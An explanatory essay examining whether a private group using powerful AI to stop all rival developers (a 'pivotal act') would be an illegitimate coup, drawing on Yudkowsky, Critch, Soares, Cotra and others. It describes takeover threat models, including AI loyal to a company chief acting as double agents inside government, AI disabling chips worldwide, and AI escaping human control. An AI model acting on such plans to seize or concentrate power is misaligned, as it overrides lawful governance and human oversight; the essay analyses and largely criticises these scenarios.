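# Legitimacy and consent objections to private groups seizing decisive control over AI

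## What would it mean for a private group to take decisive control of AI?

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers expect such a system to kill everyone unless its makers have first learned to control it, and a few of them have concluded that whoever first builds a powerful AI that reliably obeys should use it to stop everyone else from building one that doesn't. Critics reply that this would be a coup even if the motives were good, because a small group would be seizing governing power outside the lawful procedures for gaining it.

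In rough outline, the disputed scenario begins with one company that has an AI far stronger than any other. Its rivals are perhaps a year behind, and its leaders are convinced that one of them will eventually lose control of an equally strong system. They tell their own AI to prevent that. Some weeks later, nobody outside the company can train an advanced model, and no government can undo what the company has done. Nobody chose the leaders for this role and nobody can now dismiss them, though they may be right about the danger and may be decent people who would much rather have left the job to someone else.

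Here, a *private group* means a company, part of its leadership, or a small coalition that holds no public office and acts without public authorisation. *Decisive control* is the power to set and enforce rules about AI for everyone, with no one else able to resist or reverse them. This is narrower than the power concentration people usually fear. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, reserve the word "extreme" for cases where AI lets a few actors acquire power, they severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A group could have decisive control over AI and leave elections, courts and most of daily life alone. It might not do so for long, though, since whoever decides who may have advanced AI also decides who may have the weapons and medicines developed with it.

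### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, coined the term "pivotal act" for the decisive step in this scenario. *Pivotal act*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, defines it abstractly as an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* dates the article to 2015 and the term's wider spread to 2021, when MIRI released a series of conversations about AI risk. At first, "pivotal" covered disasters as well as beneficial events. By late 2021, researchers were using it only for good events that settle the outcome or make a good one far more likely, and Arbital's definition follows this later usage.

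Yudkowsky made the definition narrow on purpose, because almost any useful work on AI can claim to help a little and he wanted a word that excluded help of that kind. Arbital compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AI systems far beyond human ability. Red aces are good for humanity and black aces are fatal, and the world's researchers keep dealing until an ace turns up. A card that slows the dealing by one per cent changes nothing essential, so it is not pivotal, and by the same standard neither is curing cancer. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal.

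Arbital's candidates for a pivotal act include making some humans far more intelligent than anyone alive, copying human researchers into computers and running them at great speed, and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising. The dispute over legitimacy is about prevention, which would almost certainly involve interfering with other developers, whereas making people more intelligent need not. Here, "pivotal act" therefore means a single large action, probably taken with the help of powerful AI, that ends the danger of anyone building a catastrophic AI. Delay alone doesn't count unless someone has a plan for removing the danger in the time gained.

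The stock example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs microscopic machines to hunt down every such chip in the world. He offered this as a "mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act would require, not as something he advocated, so that people proposing a safe but feeble AI could ask whether it could do anything on that scale. He said he chose an example he could disown because he thought every known pivotal act lay outside the range of ideas that people can respectably discuss, and he expected that to continue. The example works well enough as a gauge of the necessary power, but it leaves the public without a description of what a group would actually do.

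Destroying AI chips once would gain only the time it takes to make new ones, because the chip factories and the people who know how to run them would remain. To end the danger, the machines that destroyed the chips would have to stay in place and keep destroying new ones, or somebody would have to police the factories. A single decision may set off a pivotal act of this type, but the result is a standing rule that nobody else may build advanced AI, and the means to enforce it.

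Other methods would work as well as microscopic machines. The AI researcher Andrew Critch sorts forcible shutdowns into cyber sabotage, physical sabotage, social sabotage and threats. He thinks humanity should make a large change of course, but in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he criticises such plans for trying to get the whole change from a single person, institution or AI system. MIRI's public case has also moved towards action by governments. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. The proposal for a private pivotal act is now less any organisation's programme than an answer to the question of what to do if governments fail.

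### How a company could come to be stronger than a state

Companies do not ordinarily overpower countries, and according to Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other over the last couple of years. She argues that a lead of a few months may matter much more once AI does much of the work of AI research.

A head start is worth more when research moves faster. A three-month lead is now worth three months of progress. If automated research ran ten times as fast, the same lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at today's speed. The tenfold figure is only an illustration; Cotra gives no number and stresses that the outcome depends on how sharply research accelerates. The calculation also assumes that the followers can't copy or steal what the leader has.

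She sees two ways such a gap could give a company power over a government. In the first, the government buys the company's AI. Because only AI can defend against AI at that level, the police and armed forces come to depend entirely on the one company whose systems are good enough. If those systems are loyal to the company or its chief executive, the government is in effect staffed by double agents. In the second, the company keeps its best AI to itself and uses a vast automated workforce to develop weapons that could threaten even the US military. The second way would suit a group planning a pivotal act better, because it doesn't require a customer's cooperation and gives outsiders less to notice.

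Cotra wants to prevent any private group from taking decisive control of AI. She thinks the obvious remedy, keeping several companies level, would be hard to engineer, and also risky because a tight race leaves less time to make the systems safe. She would rather require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law over the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. A third party would need to check compliance with both requirements.

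The pseudonymous nonplus (2026) roughly estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post of 26 November for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. Routes through the head of an AI company make up about 8%. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. The company share is low chiefly because the firm's own government can notice when the firm grows too strong and step in.

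These figures combine gut estimates with the results of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges around them are wide. They assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. For someone who gives the second assumption even odds, the 8% falls to 4%. The figures also don't quite measure the scenario at issue here, because the 23% includes a group that seizes power out of ambition but excludes one that performs a pivotal act and then gives up its power. According to *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, a post about a study by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, some specialists who worry about deliberate seizures of power have mostly company chiefs in mind, and others mostly heads of state.

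Cotra and nonplus disagree less than they may seem to. Nonplus sees the government as the obstacle, and Cotra describes how dependence or ignorance might remove it. Both draw on the idea, which Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* spells out, that even dictators have needed other people to carry out their orders and that AI workers could end that need.

Jake Steckler doubts that hard power is so easy to seize. He once commanded a US military unit with some $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. In his judgement, a swarm of AI agents in full control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it, because soldiers operate and guard the equipment and most of it isn't connected to the internet. Armed forces also change slowly. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Steckler recalls that the US nuclear command system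 used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, until 2019. He grants that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but he thinks it unlikely that it would overcome all of them together, or do so before the world noticed.

Steckler is writing about AI that has escaped human control, and only part of his argument applies to a company. The helicopters would be just as hard for a company to disable. But a company has staff, money, contracts and a legal right to operate, none of which a rogue AI has. A pivotal act might also not require defeating an army, at least at first. Stead and Hobbs note that three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity and that one Taiwanese manufacturer makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, so there are fewer places to strike than "all GPUs" suggests. Armies would become an obstacle once states wanted their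 chips back, so Steckler's scepticism seems to apply more strongly to keeping control than to taking it.

Others expect the capability soon. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview that he sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His estimate covers what an AI could do but leaves open who, if anyone, would direct it. A private pivotal act is mostly a thought experiment if Steckler is right, but if Christiano is right, people inside a few companies might have to decide whether to attempt one before any public body has told them how it would classify such an act.

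### Restraining oneself and restricting others

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and wrote that no incident had prompted it. The company wanted better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and better alignment, meaning more confidence that the model would behave as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

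Anthropic needed no authority over anyone to make the decision, whether or not it was a good one. It controlled the computers and employed the staff, and no rival had to do anything differently. Customers and investors may have been disappointed, but they had no right to a new model by a particular date. If Anthropic had instead used its AI to switch off OpenAI's data centres for the same six weeks, out of the same concern for safety, it would have needed a right to decide what other people could do with their own property and work.

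Amodei observes the same boundary in his essay. He lists Anthropic's voluntary measures under one heading and, under another, proposes principles for AI legislation, which a legislature would have to pass and which would bind everyone. A company can argue for rules without imposing them. Buying up most of the world's supply of chips would be closer to the boundary, because the company would be using only its own money but would leave its rivals unable to build. Property rights settle whether that is legal, but perhaps not much else. Decisive control clearly crosses the boundary, since by definition nobody else could resist it.

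Self-restraint can't achieve what a pivotal act is meant to achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Anthropic's step and argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If that is right, some actors must restrict others, and the remaining question is who may do so and by what right.

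### Justification, legitimacy and authority

Suppose people keep dropping litter on a street. A resident who picks it up every morning needs nobody's permission. One day she sees a man about to tip a bag of broken glass into the playground, and she snatches the bag from him. She has interfered with him, but most people would say she was *justified*, meaning that there was sufficient moral reason to do it. Encouraged, she writes rules against littering, makes herself a badge and begins to fine passers-by.

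Her rules may be excellent, and the street may be cleaner than ever, but she still lacks *legitimacy*, the moral right to make and enforce rules for others. She also lacks *authority*, the power to place others under a duty to obey. A man who has dropped a wrapper already ought to pick it up, and her telling him to doesn't add to that duty, though an instruction from a properly appointed warden would.

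Philosophers disagree about how these three are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes John Simmons's view, which separates justification from legitimacy. For Simmons, justifying the state means showing that having one is morally better than having none, but a particular state has a right to your obedience only if you have actually consented. For Joseph Raz, someone has authority over you, roughly, if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. An AI company that accepted Simmons's view would have to ask for people's consent, while one that accepted Raz's might hope that being right about AI was enough. Much of the argument over superior knowledge is about whether that hope is reasonable.

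Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, divides up the problem in a way that suits private companies particularly well. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he asks three questions about any power that some people hold over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to use it. The corresponding standards are substantive justification, procedural legitimacy and proper authority. His terms don't exactly match those in the litter case. By "authority" he means the right to exercise power, which is close to what was called "legitimacy" in the litter case, and which the woman with the badge lacked. By "procedural legitimacy" he means that the powerful keep within limits, follow known rules, treat like cases alike, and answer to people who can challenge and replace them.

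These questions apply to companies even though they are not states. Lazar defines governing as setting, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works, and he thinks the standards apply with some force wherever the stakes are comparable to those of state power. A worldwide ban on training advanced AI surely has comparable stakes. He also holds that the right to govern must come from democratic authorisation and that competence alone does not confer it. However, he assumes the need for democratic authorisation more than he argues for it, and a follower of Raz would not accept it.

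In Lazar's own litter example, a town decides to appoint a hundred special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day they start giving orders, but none of them can prove they were appointed. Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to give them authority, because the people subject to it cannot tell that they have it. An AI company that claimed secret approval from a president or a security agency would be in much the same position.

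This doesn't make unauthorised power wrong in every case. Lazar allows that a good enough end could make even authoritarian means permissible, all things considered. But he holds that something objectionable remains even then, and that such means are permissible only when no less objectionable means would achieve a comparably valuable end. The woman in the playground easily meets this last condition, because she had no time to call a warden.

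### The objection in premises

The case against a private pivotal act is easier to test when its steps are separate.

1. A private group that stops all other developers, and keeps them stopped, is making and enforcing rules for people outside the group. It governs them.
2. To govern others legitimately, a group needs a right to govern them. Good motives do not supply that right, and neither does knowing more than everyone else.
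3. The people whom the group would govern have not consented, and the consent they might give if they were fully informed is no substitute.
4. With decisive control in its hands, the group would answer to nobody able to sanction, overrule or remove it.
5. Outsiders could not verify what the group, or the AI acting for it, was really after, so they would have no good grounds for trusting it without such checks.
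6. An emergency can justify a particular act of interference. It does not give the person who acts a right to rule.
7. Therefore a private group that took decisive control would rule without legitimacy, and its taking of control would be a coup whatever its motives.

The premises differ in kind. The fourth nearly follows from the definition of decisive control, because a group that had bound itself so firmly that others could remove it would not have decisive control. The fifth is a claim about what people can find out, and better methods of inspecting AI systems and the companies that own them could make it false. The second and third are moral claims that philosophers have disputed for centuries. If either is false, the conclusion no longer follows, although the fourth and fifth would still support a complaint about how the group used its power.

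A defender of the pivotal act might dispute the first premise by arguing that destroying some chips is a single act of prevention, after which the group's involvement ends. That reply would work if destroying the chips ended the danger. But people can make more chips, so the group would have to stay and stop them, which looks much more like policing. The reply works better for a pivotal act that leaves other developers alone, such as making some people far more intelligent. The objection as stated does not apply to such an act.

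A defender can also accept the whole argument, including its conclusion. The conclusion is about legitimacy, and an illegitimate act can still be right if the alternative is that everyone dies. But this defender can no longer claim that others must obey the group, and must explain why no less objectionable means would have worked and what the group will do with its power afterward.

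## Why do some people think a small group would have to do it?

People who defend a private pivotal act don't usually claim that a company is the right body to set the world's AI policy. They think that when the moment comes, no better body will be ready to act. Andrew Critch disagrees with them, but by 2022 he had heard their argument from dozens of people, and he reduced it to three steps:

1. Advanced AI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
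2. If the first group to build a safe one allows other projects to continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one in the end, and humanity will go extinct.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AI to find and destroy the hardware that the other projects depend on.

Critch accepts the first step. He also accepts the second, but would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". This matters for the third step because if other projects continue because the world allows them to, somebody other than the group could stop them. Critch expects a company to develop some startling abilities well before it has an AI that could shut everyone else down. The company could show these abilities to influential people who had thought them impossible, and those people could help bring in regulation. To reach the third step, a defender must therefore also claim that nobody else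 will act in time, and most of the dispute about necessity is over this claim.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that there might be so little time because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can, and weaker ones to follow. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

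A careful developer can't solve this problem by building only weak systems. A sponge is safe too, Yudkowsky remarks, but it won't prevent a careless rival (his example is Facebook's AI laboratory) from destroying the world six months later. He also thinks there is no pivotal act that a weak, and therefore harmless, AI could perform. People can't stop all the other developers unaided, because those developers would resist and are about as capable as they are. And an AI that can do what its makers couldn't work out for themselves is, in his view, already dangerous. So whoever acts must control something very powerful, and must use it in the few months or years before others have the same.

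### Would governments act first?

Yudkowsky's low expectations of governments come mostly from how they have handled other dangers. In one of the conversations that MIRI released in 2021, he argued about this with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Ngo asked how governments would respond to advanced AI, and Yudkowsky's simplest guess was that they wouldn't. He expected them to prepare about as much as they had for the mortgage crisis of 2007 before any mortgages defaulted. If a government did react, he expected it to be incompetent in ways that nobody could have predicted in detail. Early in the Covid pandemic, for instance, the US drug regulator stopped hospitals from using their own tests while the official ones were giving bad results. The most cooperation he could imagine was what the United States and the Soviet Union had managed over nuclear war, and he doubted that governments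 could still do even that much. The two countries had installed a direct line between their leaders and taken care to avoid steps that might end in a full nuclear exchange.

Ngo suggested that the testing ban might instead show that governments will restrict a new technology, even at colossal expense, when they see a small risk of large harm. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was looking for a way to describe a massive failure so that the next attempt would go well. Ngo said that he wasn't predicting success, only objecting to what looked to him like choosing the most pessimistic readings. He then asked what could have led anyone to predict the unprecedentedly severe lockdowns in many countries, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted them.

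Ngo gave a better example in a later conversation. He suggested that someone in the 1930s with Yudkowsky's outlook would have expected people to be building nuclear bombs in their back yards thirty years after the first one, with governments too incompetent to stop them. Both agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, which Yudkowsky explained by saying that nobody has an incentive to start a global nuclear war. Ngo conceded that AI would be harder to control because it is so much more useful, but he expected control to become easier to plan as people learned how the technology works. Knowing how uranium enrichment works made it possible to design arms control, and tracking computing power might serve the same purpose for AI.

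Defenders of pivotal acts most often cite gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, in order to study them. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, used it to argue against Critch's hope that demonstrations would move governments. He wrote that the world had already seen frightening demonstrations of this kind and had plenty of ideas for rules, yet had not banned the research. He thought this research should be much easier to ban than dangerous AI, because everybody knows what a plague is and there is no giant economic incentive to continue. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and then they could talk about the much harder thing.

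This is a single case, and others point the other way. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China, a costly and disruptive measure with no equivalent in virology, although a government that wants to stay ahead in AI may not want to stop developing it. A pandemic also hurts citizens more than it threatens the state, whereas officials might fear for themselves if an AI could plainly overthrow their government.

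The virology case has changed since 2022. Think Global Health describes a 2025 US executive order that paused domestic gain-of-function research until the government had revised its policy. The order also called for a plan to oversee research done without federal money. In *Caring, the problem within*, an essay for a campaign against risky research, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson counts thirteen years of effort before the order came, and notes that the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. So a powerful government can change its policy, though late and rather suddenly. But Yudkowsky was talking about an effective, globally coordinated ban, and one country's pause falls far short of that. If he is right about how AI spreads, a ban with gaps would only delay the danger.

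Some of his critics find this attitude inconsistent. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an AI Impacts essay by the researcher Katja Grace, includes an imaginary conversation in which people spend fifteen years trying to build a godlike, perfectly good AI. They find it too hard, then dismiss the idea of stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating many people. She has a point that people can be ambitious about technology while ruling out ambitious coordination. Still, building the AI could be worth attempting even if a worldwide ban is out of reach, since building it requires a few hundred people to agree and a ban requires every major government to agree. This defense is weaker if the AI must then hold off those same governments.

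### Soares and the hand-back promise

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reports that when he says some people will probably need to do a pivotal act, others ask whether a small subset of humanity should have so much control over everyone's fate. He agrees that it shouldn't. He calls it "morally imperative" that a small group not directly decide how the future goes, and he would much prefer a healthy, competent worldwide collaboration. But he sees no such collaboration, so he thinks the job falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it. He also doesn't expect design by committee to go well, judging by how committee-driven institutions function now.

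Soares would divide the job in two. The group would end the danger that someone will destroy the world with AI, and make no lasting decisions about anything else. It would then pass the larger questions to some process that leaves people room to go on learning morally. He doesn't want any company, government or nation, or even present-day humanity as a whole, to fix its moral opinions permanently, and he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had done so two thousand years ago. An immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future would therefore be a bad way to hand over these questions. In a footnote he mentions the "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from extinction, thinks carefully before committing to anything. He adds that it needn't take much calendar time if aligned AI systems, or human minds running on computers, do much of the thinking.

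Haydn Belfield, who works on AI governance, commented on Soares's essay that planning on a pivotal act was "risky and dangerous" and that nobody yet knew how feasible worldwide collaboration was. He favoured more research on an agreement that states would make before anyone deployed a system capable of such an act. Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the essay, replied that there wouldn't be time. In less than a year, AI had gone from losing to human professionals at Go to being unbeatable, and he expected it to pass human scientists at a similar speed, in one year or perhaps five. He thought most hopes for governance needed something more like fifty years. He also said that eventually anybody with a mass-market computer would be able to train an AI that could destroy the world.

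Belfield thought fifty years was too pessimistic. Theorists had largely worked out nuclear deterrence by about 1960, and the superpowers reached an arms control agreement in 1972. The New START treaty took about two years. He also expected major states and large companies to have access to dangerous AI long before individuals did, so the big powers could agree among themselves first and then restrict everyone else.

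His other example, the ban on biological weapons, is weaker support for his argument. Britain proposed it in 1968 and states signed it in 1972. But Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, pointed out in one of the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky that the treaty had no provisions for verification, because the powers didn't care much about those weapons, and that the Soviet Union kept a secret programme. He added that the nuclear and chemical agreements did include verification and that it worked. So governments can evidently sign an agreement within five years, but it is less clear whether they would sign one they could verify. An unenforced statement of principles about AI would not end the emergency Soares describes.

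If Soares is right that a small group has to act, the outcome depends on the *hand-back promise*, the group's undertaking to give up decisive control once the danger has passed. Some of his reasons for optimism suggest that humanity could find a good process for passing on the decision if given the chance. He argues that human science has a good record with problems that looked hard, and that people could take their time if they didn't risk destruction tomorrow. He adds that alignment researchers, though few, have already made progress on this, and he doesn't think the problem is very tricky. But a group in control could know of an excellent process and not use it.

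He argues that anyone who solves alignment well enough to survive must be very competent and sane, and that such people are more likely to be willing to give the power away. That may be true of a small team of researchers who understood the problem deeply, but the argument is weaker for a company whose AI does much of the alignment work. The people who understand alignment are also not necessarily the people who give the orders.

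Soares also appeals to self-interest. He says most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, and would rather leave room to grow. This is probably his best reason, since it doesn't depend on people being generous. But a ruler can stay open to changing their morals without giving up power, and someone who expects to become wiser may very much want to be in charge when that happens.

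Soares also cites the character of the field. As far as he knows, every serious alignment researcher is trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future, and they take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. He thinks a cynic would not have predicted this. He may be right, but these were the stated intentions of people who did not have decisive control over AI, and someone who wanted that control would have every reason to state the same ones, so past seizures of power are a better test of such promises.

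Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares guesses that it would make little or no difference whether an AI applied this proposal to him alone or to all of humanity, because his wiser self would choose to consult everyone. He may well be right about himself, but nobody else is in a position to know.

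One reader of *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* objected that no neutral procedure exists for the group to hand things over to. Somebody has to decide whose wishes count and how to combine them, and every way of doing so favours some values over others. The reader didn't think this was a disaster, only that the group would still influence the future by choosing the procedure. A defender of the essay replied that people who reflect tend to agree on the big questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and can each follow their own preferences on matters of taste. If that's true, most reasonable procedures would lead to similar outcomes and the choice between them would matter less, though the group would still have made it for everyone.

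The promise also covers only the end of the group's rule. Before the handover, the group would enforce a ban on everybody else and decide for itself when the danger was over. Soares says very little about who governs in the meantime, though he writes a lot about not settling the distant future. His essay is a much better reply to the fear of permanent rule than to the objection that the group had no right to rule at all.

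### The harm of planning for it

Critch thinks planning a pivotal act does damage years before anyone carries it out. The company has to prepare by hiring people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and he expects other institutions to notice and stop cooperating. As the company grows, its staff no longer all know one another, and a new employee who voices an ordinary doubt starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines being a chief executive who has hired developers willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good. The executive would have to wonder whether one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company.

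Rivals hear about the plan too, if only because people change jobs. They learn that another company means to destroy their equipment, and they may fear for their own safety if the attack goes wrong. So they hurry to build the technology first, perhaps to carry out a pivotal act of their own, and take more risks. Once the company has the technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it before somebody can stop them, even if they have not checked that the AI is safe. Critch wrote in 2022 that no successful AI laboratory was planning a pivotal act, at least not alone, and that he was thankful for it.

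Wentworth argued that one group could carry out a pivotal act far more easily than the major governments could agree on one. Critch objected that he was judging the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it. Wentworth saw the point but answered that Critch had only listed problems, when the question that mattered was whether aiming for an act by one group would reduce the chance of extinction more than aiming for one by the major governments together. He believed that aiming for an act by one group made success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after counting how everyone else would react, and that this far outweighed the problems.

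Wentworth is right that a list of costs can't show that a plan is worse than its alternatives. But he doesn't derive his own multiplier, which has to be enormous for his argument to hold. Critch's follow-up partly supplies the missing comparison. He proposes that several states and companies each build part of a protective system, such as devices in different countries that could disable computers running a rogue AI. He argues that this would be safer than a single act and more feasible, because it wouldn't keep setting off alarms or require a laboratory full of people who think like villains. He says that the coordination problems are very difficult and doesn't estimate the odds of solving them.

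In a comment on that essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and that a proposal can easily sound milder when it leaves out the details. That's a fair complaint about Critch's sketch. A shared system would also need force, though whether public bodies acting together would have a better claim to use it is a separate question.

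Another participant in the discussion argued that nobody should found a company in order to do a pivotal act, but that a good person who happens to end up with the necessary AI should use it. That would avoid the years of hostile recruitment. The participant thought it wouldn't speed up the race either, since good developers would be happy for any other good developer to get there first. But this works only if the leading developers consider one another good. A company that thinks its rivals are reckless is unlikely to be reassured when it hears that one of them intends to act if it can.

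### Is such an act likely to be needed?

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), several members of Google DeepMind's alignment team responded to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for despair, speaking for themselves and not for the company. The points that divided them most included the ones the case for a pivotal act depends on: that developers can't cooperate to avoid building dangerous AI, and that no weak act would be enough. When a reader asked whether they rejected pivotal acts on factual or moral grounds, one of them answered that the main disagreement was factual. Most of them thought it unlikely that "a discrete action by a small group of people" would be necessary. They also shared Critch's worries about the idea itself.

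Rohin Shah, who heads the company's work on the safety and alignment of general AI, took a similar view more recently. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and expected researchers to see problems coming and be able to work on them step by step. Someone who believes this can accept that AI might cause extinction and still reject the second step of the argument. If the next project will probably not build a lethal system, the first group has much less to prevent, and so much less to justify the harm its attempt might do.

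### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 50% if nobody acts. A company's attempt at a pivotal act has a 20% chance of success, and success cuts the risk to 5%. Failure leaves the risk at 50% plus *r*, the number of percentage points that the race adds. The overall risk, in per cent, is then

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (50 + *r*) = 41 + 0.8*r*.

If the race adds nothing, the attempt lowers the risk from 50% to 41%. Each point that the race adds cancels 0.8 points of that nine-point reduction, so the risk is back at 50% when *r* is 9 ÷ 0.8, or 11.25. Above that, the attempt makes the world's destruction more likely, even if the group sincerely means to prevent it.

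The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumptions | Risk with the attempt, if the race adds nothing | Points the race can add before the plan stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 41% | 11.25 |
| The attempt has a 5% chance of success | 47.75% | about 2.4 |
| The risk is only 10% if nobody acts | 9% | 1.25 |
| Governments could try instead, with a 10% chance of the same cut and no race | 41% | about 5.6 |

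The third row is close to the DeepMind researchers' view that when the danger is smaller, very little racing is enough to spoil the plan. The last row makes the comparison Wentworth asked for. The governments are half as likely to succeed as the company, but their attempt causes no race, so it lowers the risk to 45.5%. The company now has to beat that figure instead of 50%. If Wentworth is right that the governments' chance is tiny, the last row is nearly the same as the first. The formula leaves out some things people care about, including the possibility that the group succeeds and then keeps its power.

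If the race instead adds only two points, the attempt lowers the risk from 50% to 42.6%. That large gain might justify the attempt, but it would not make the company's rule legitimate. A parliament could put the same figures into the same formula and get the same result, so the figures don't show why the company should be entitled to decide instead of the parliament. The company would also have chosen the figures, and a rival that assumed a bigger race effect would conclude that the same attempt was reckless.

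In the argument over Critch's views, one defender of pivotal acts compared them to releasing a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses. The defender thought releasing it was obviously right, because official approval would take at least a decade and people would die in the meantime. If the virus worked, the benefits would far outweigh the harms. But whoever released it would have infected eight billion people without asking them, and saving lives wouldn't settle whether that person had the right to decide for them, or to do it again.

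## Is it still a coup if the group means well and knows more than others?

Defenders of a pivotal act dislike the word "coup", and they have a point. Generals who stage a coup usually arrest people, but a group that disabled every AI chip in France could leave the president in office and parliament in session, and might sincerely want both to remain.

Political scientists who compile lists of coups would not include this case. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier definitions by target, plotters and methods. Their own definition covers illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. AI researchers don't belong to the state apparatus, and the group in France has removed nobody. Powell and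 Thyne exclude the events of December 1964 in South Vietnam, when officers dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, because the president kept his post. They also exclude the fall of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979, because the army that overthrew him was Tanzanian. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d’État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, similarly require a faction of the country's own elite to seize executive office.

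These definitions are narrow so that researchers can study coups separately from mutinies, civil wars, revolutions and invasions. That is a good reason for classifying events this way, but the South Vietnamese lost their legislature whether or not the event counts as a coup. Critics of pivotal acts use "coup" more widely, for any unlawful seizure of governing power by a small group. "Conquest" might be more exact for most of the world, since the group would be foreign, and the critics' objection would be just as strong if they used that word.

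A group that means well still carries out a coup if it takes governing power, at least under Powell and Thyne's narrow definition, which requires neither violence nor bad motives. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, describes a plan to shut down rival projects "forcibly (even if nonviolently)", and most coups are bloodless too. Powell and Thyne leave motives out partly because coup leaders almost always say they are acting for democracy and freedom. They count the 2005 coup in Mauritania even though its leaders went on to hold elections and barred soldiers from standing.

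### Does stopping other developers amount to governing?

Once the chips were gone, people would start to make more. Suppose the French parliament votes money for a new chip factory. The group can let the factory open, or it can stop the factory and overrule the parliament. Many other states would also try to rebuild, since the chips that train AI models also help to forecast the weather, render films and read medical scans, and the group would face the same choice with each of them. It would have to decide how many chips a weather service may have, whether a particular data centre is over the limit, and what to do about one that is. The group would then be doing the jobs that states give to a legislature, the courts and the police.

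A reader once asked Yudkowsky whether the nearest authority wouldn't arrest the team and confiscate its AI as soon as the GPUs melted. Yudkowsky replied that machines able to find and melt every GPU on Earth could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. (He also said he couldn't see how anyone would realistically get into that position, and he didn't expect the labs' present owners or governments to go along with it knowingly.) His reply answers the question about arrest, but a group that can hold off every police force in the world has the kind of power by which states rule, and more of it than any state has.

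Fried's *Who Governs the Machine* describes how governments and AI companies are already competing to set the rules for the most advanced models, and treats this as a contest over sovereignty. Each side can still refuse the other something, but after a successful pivotal act only the company could do so.

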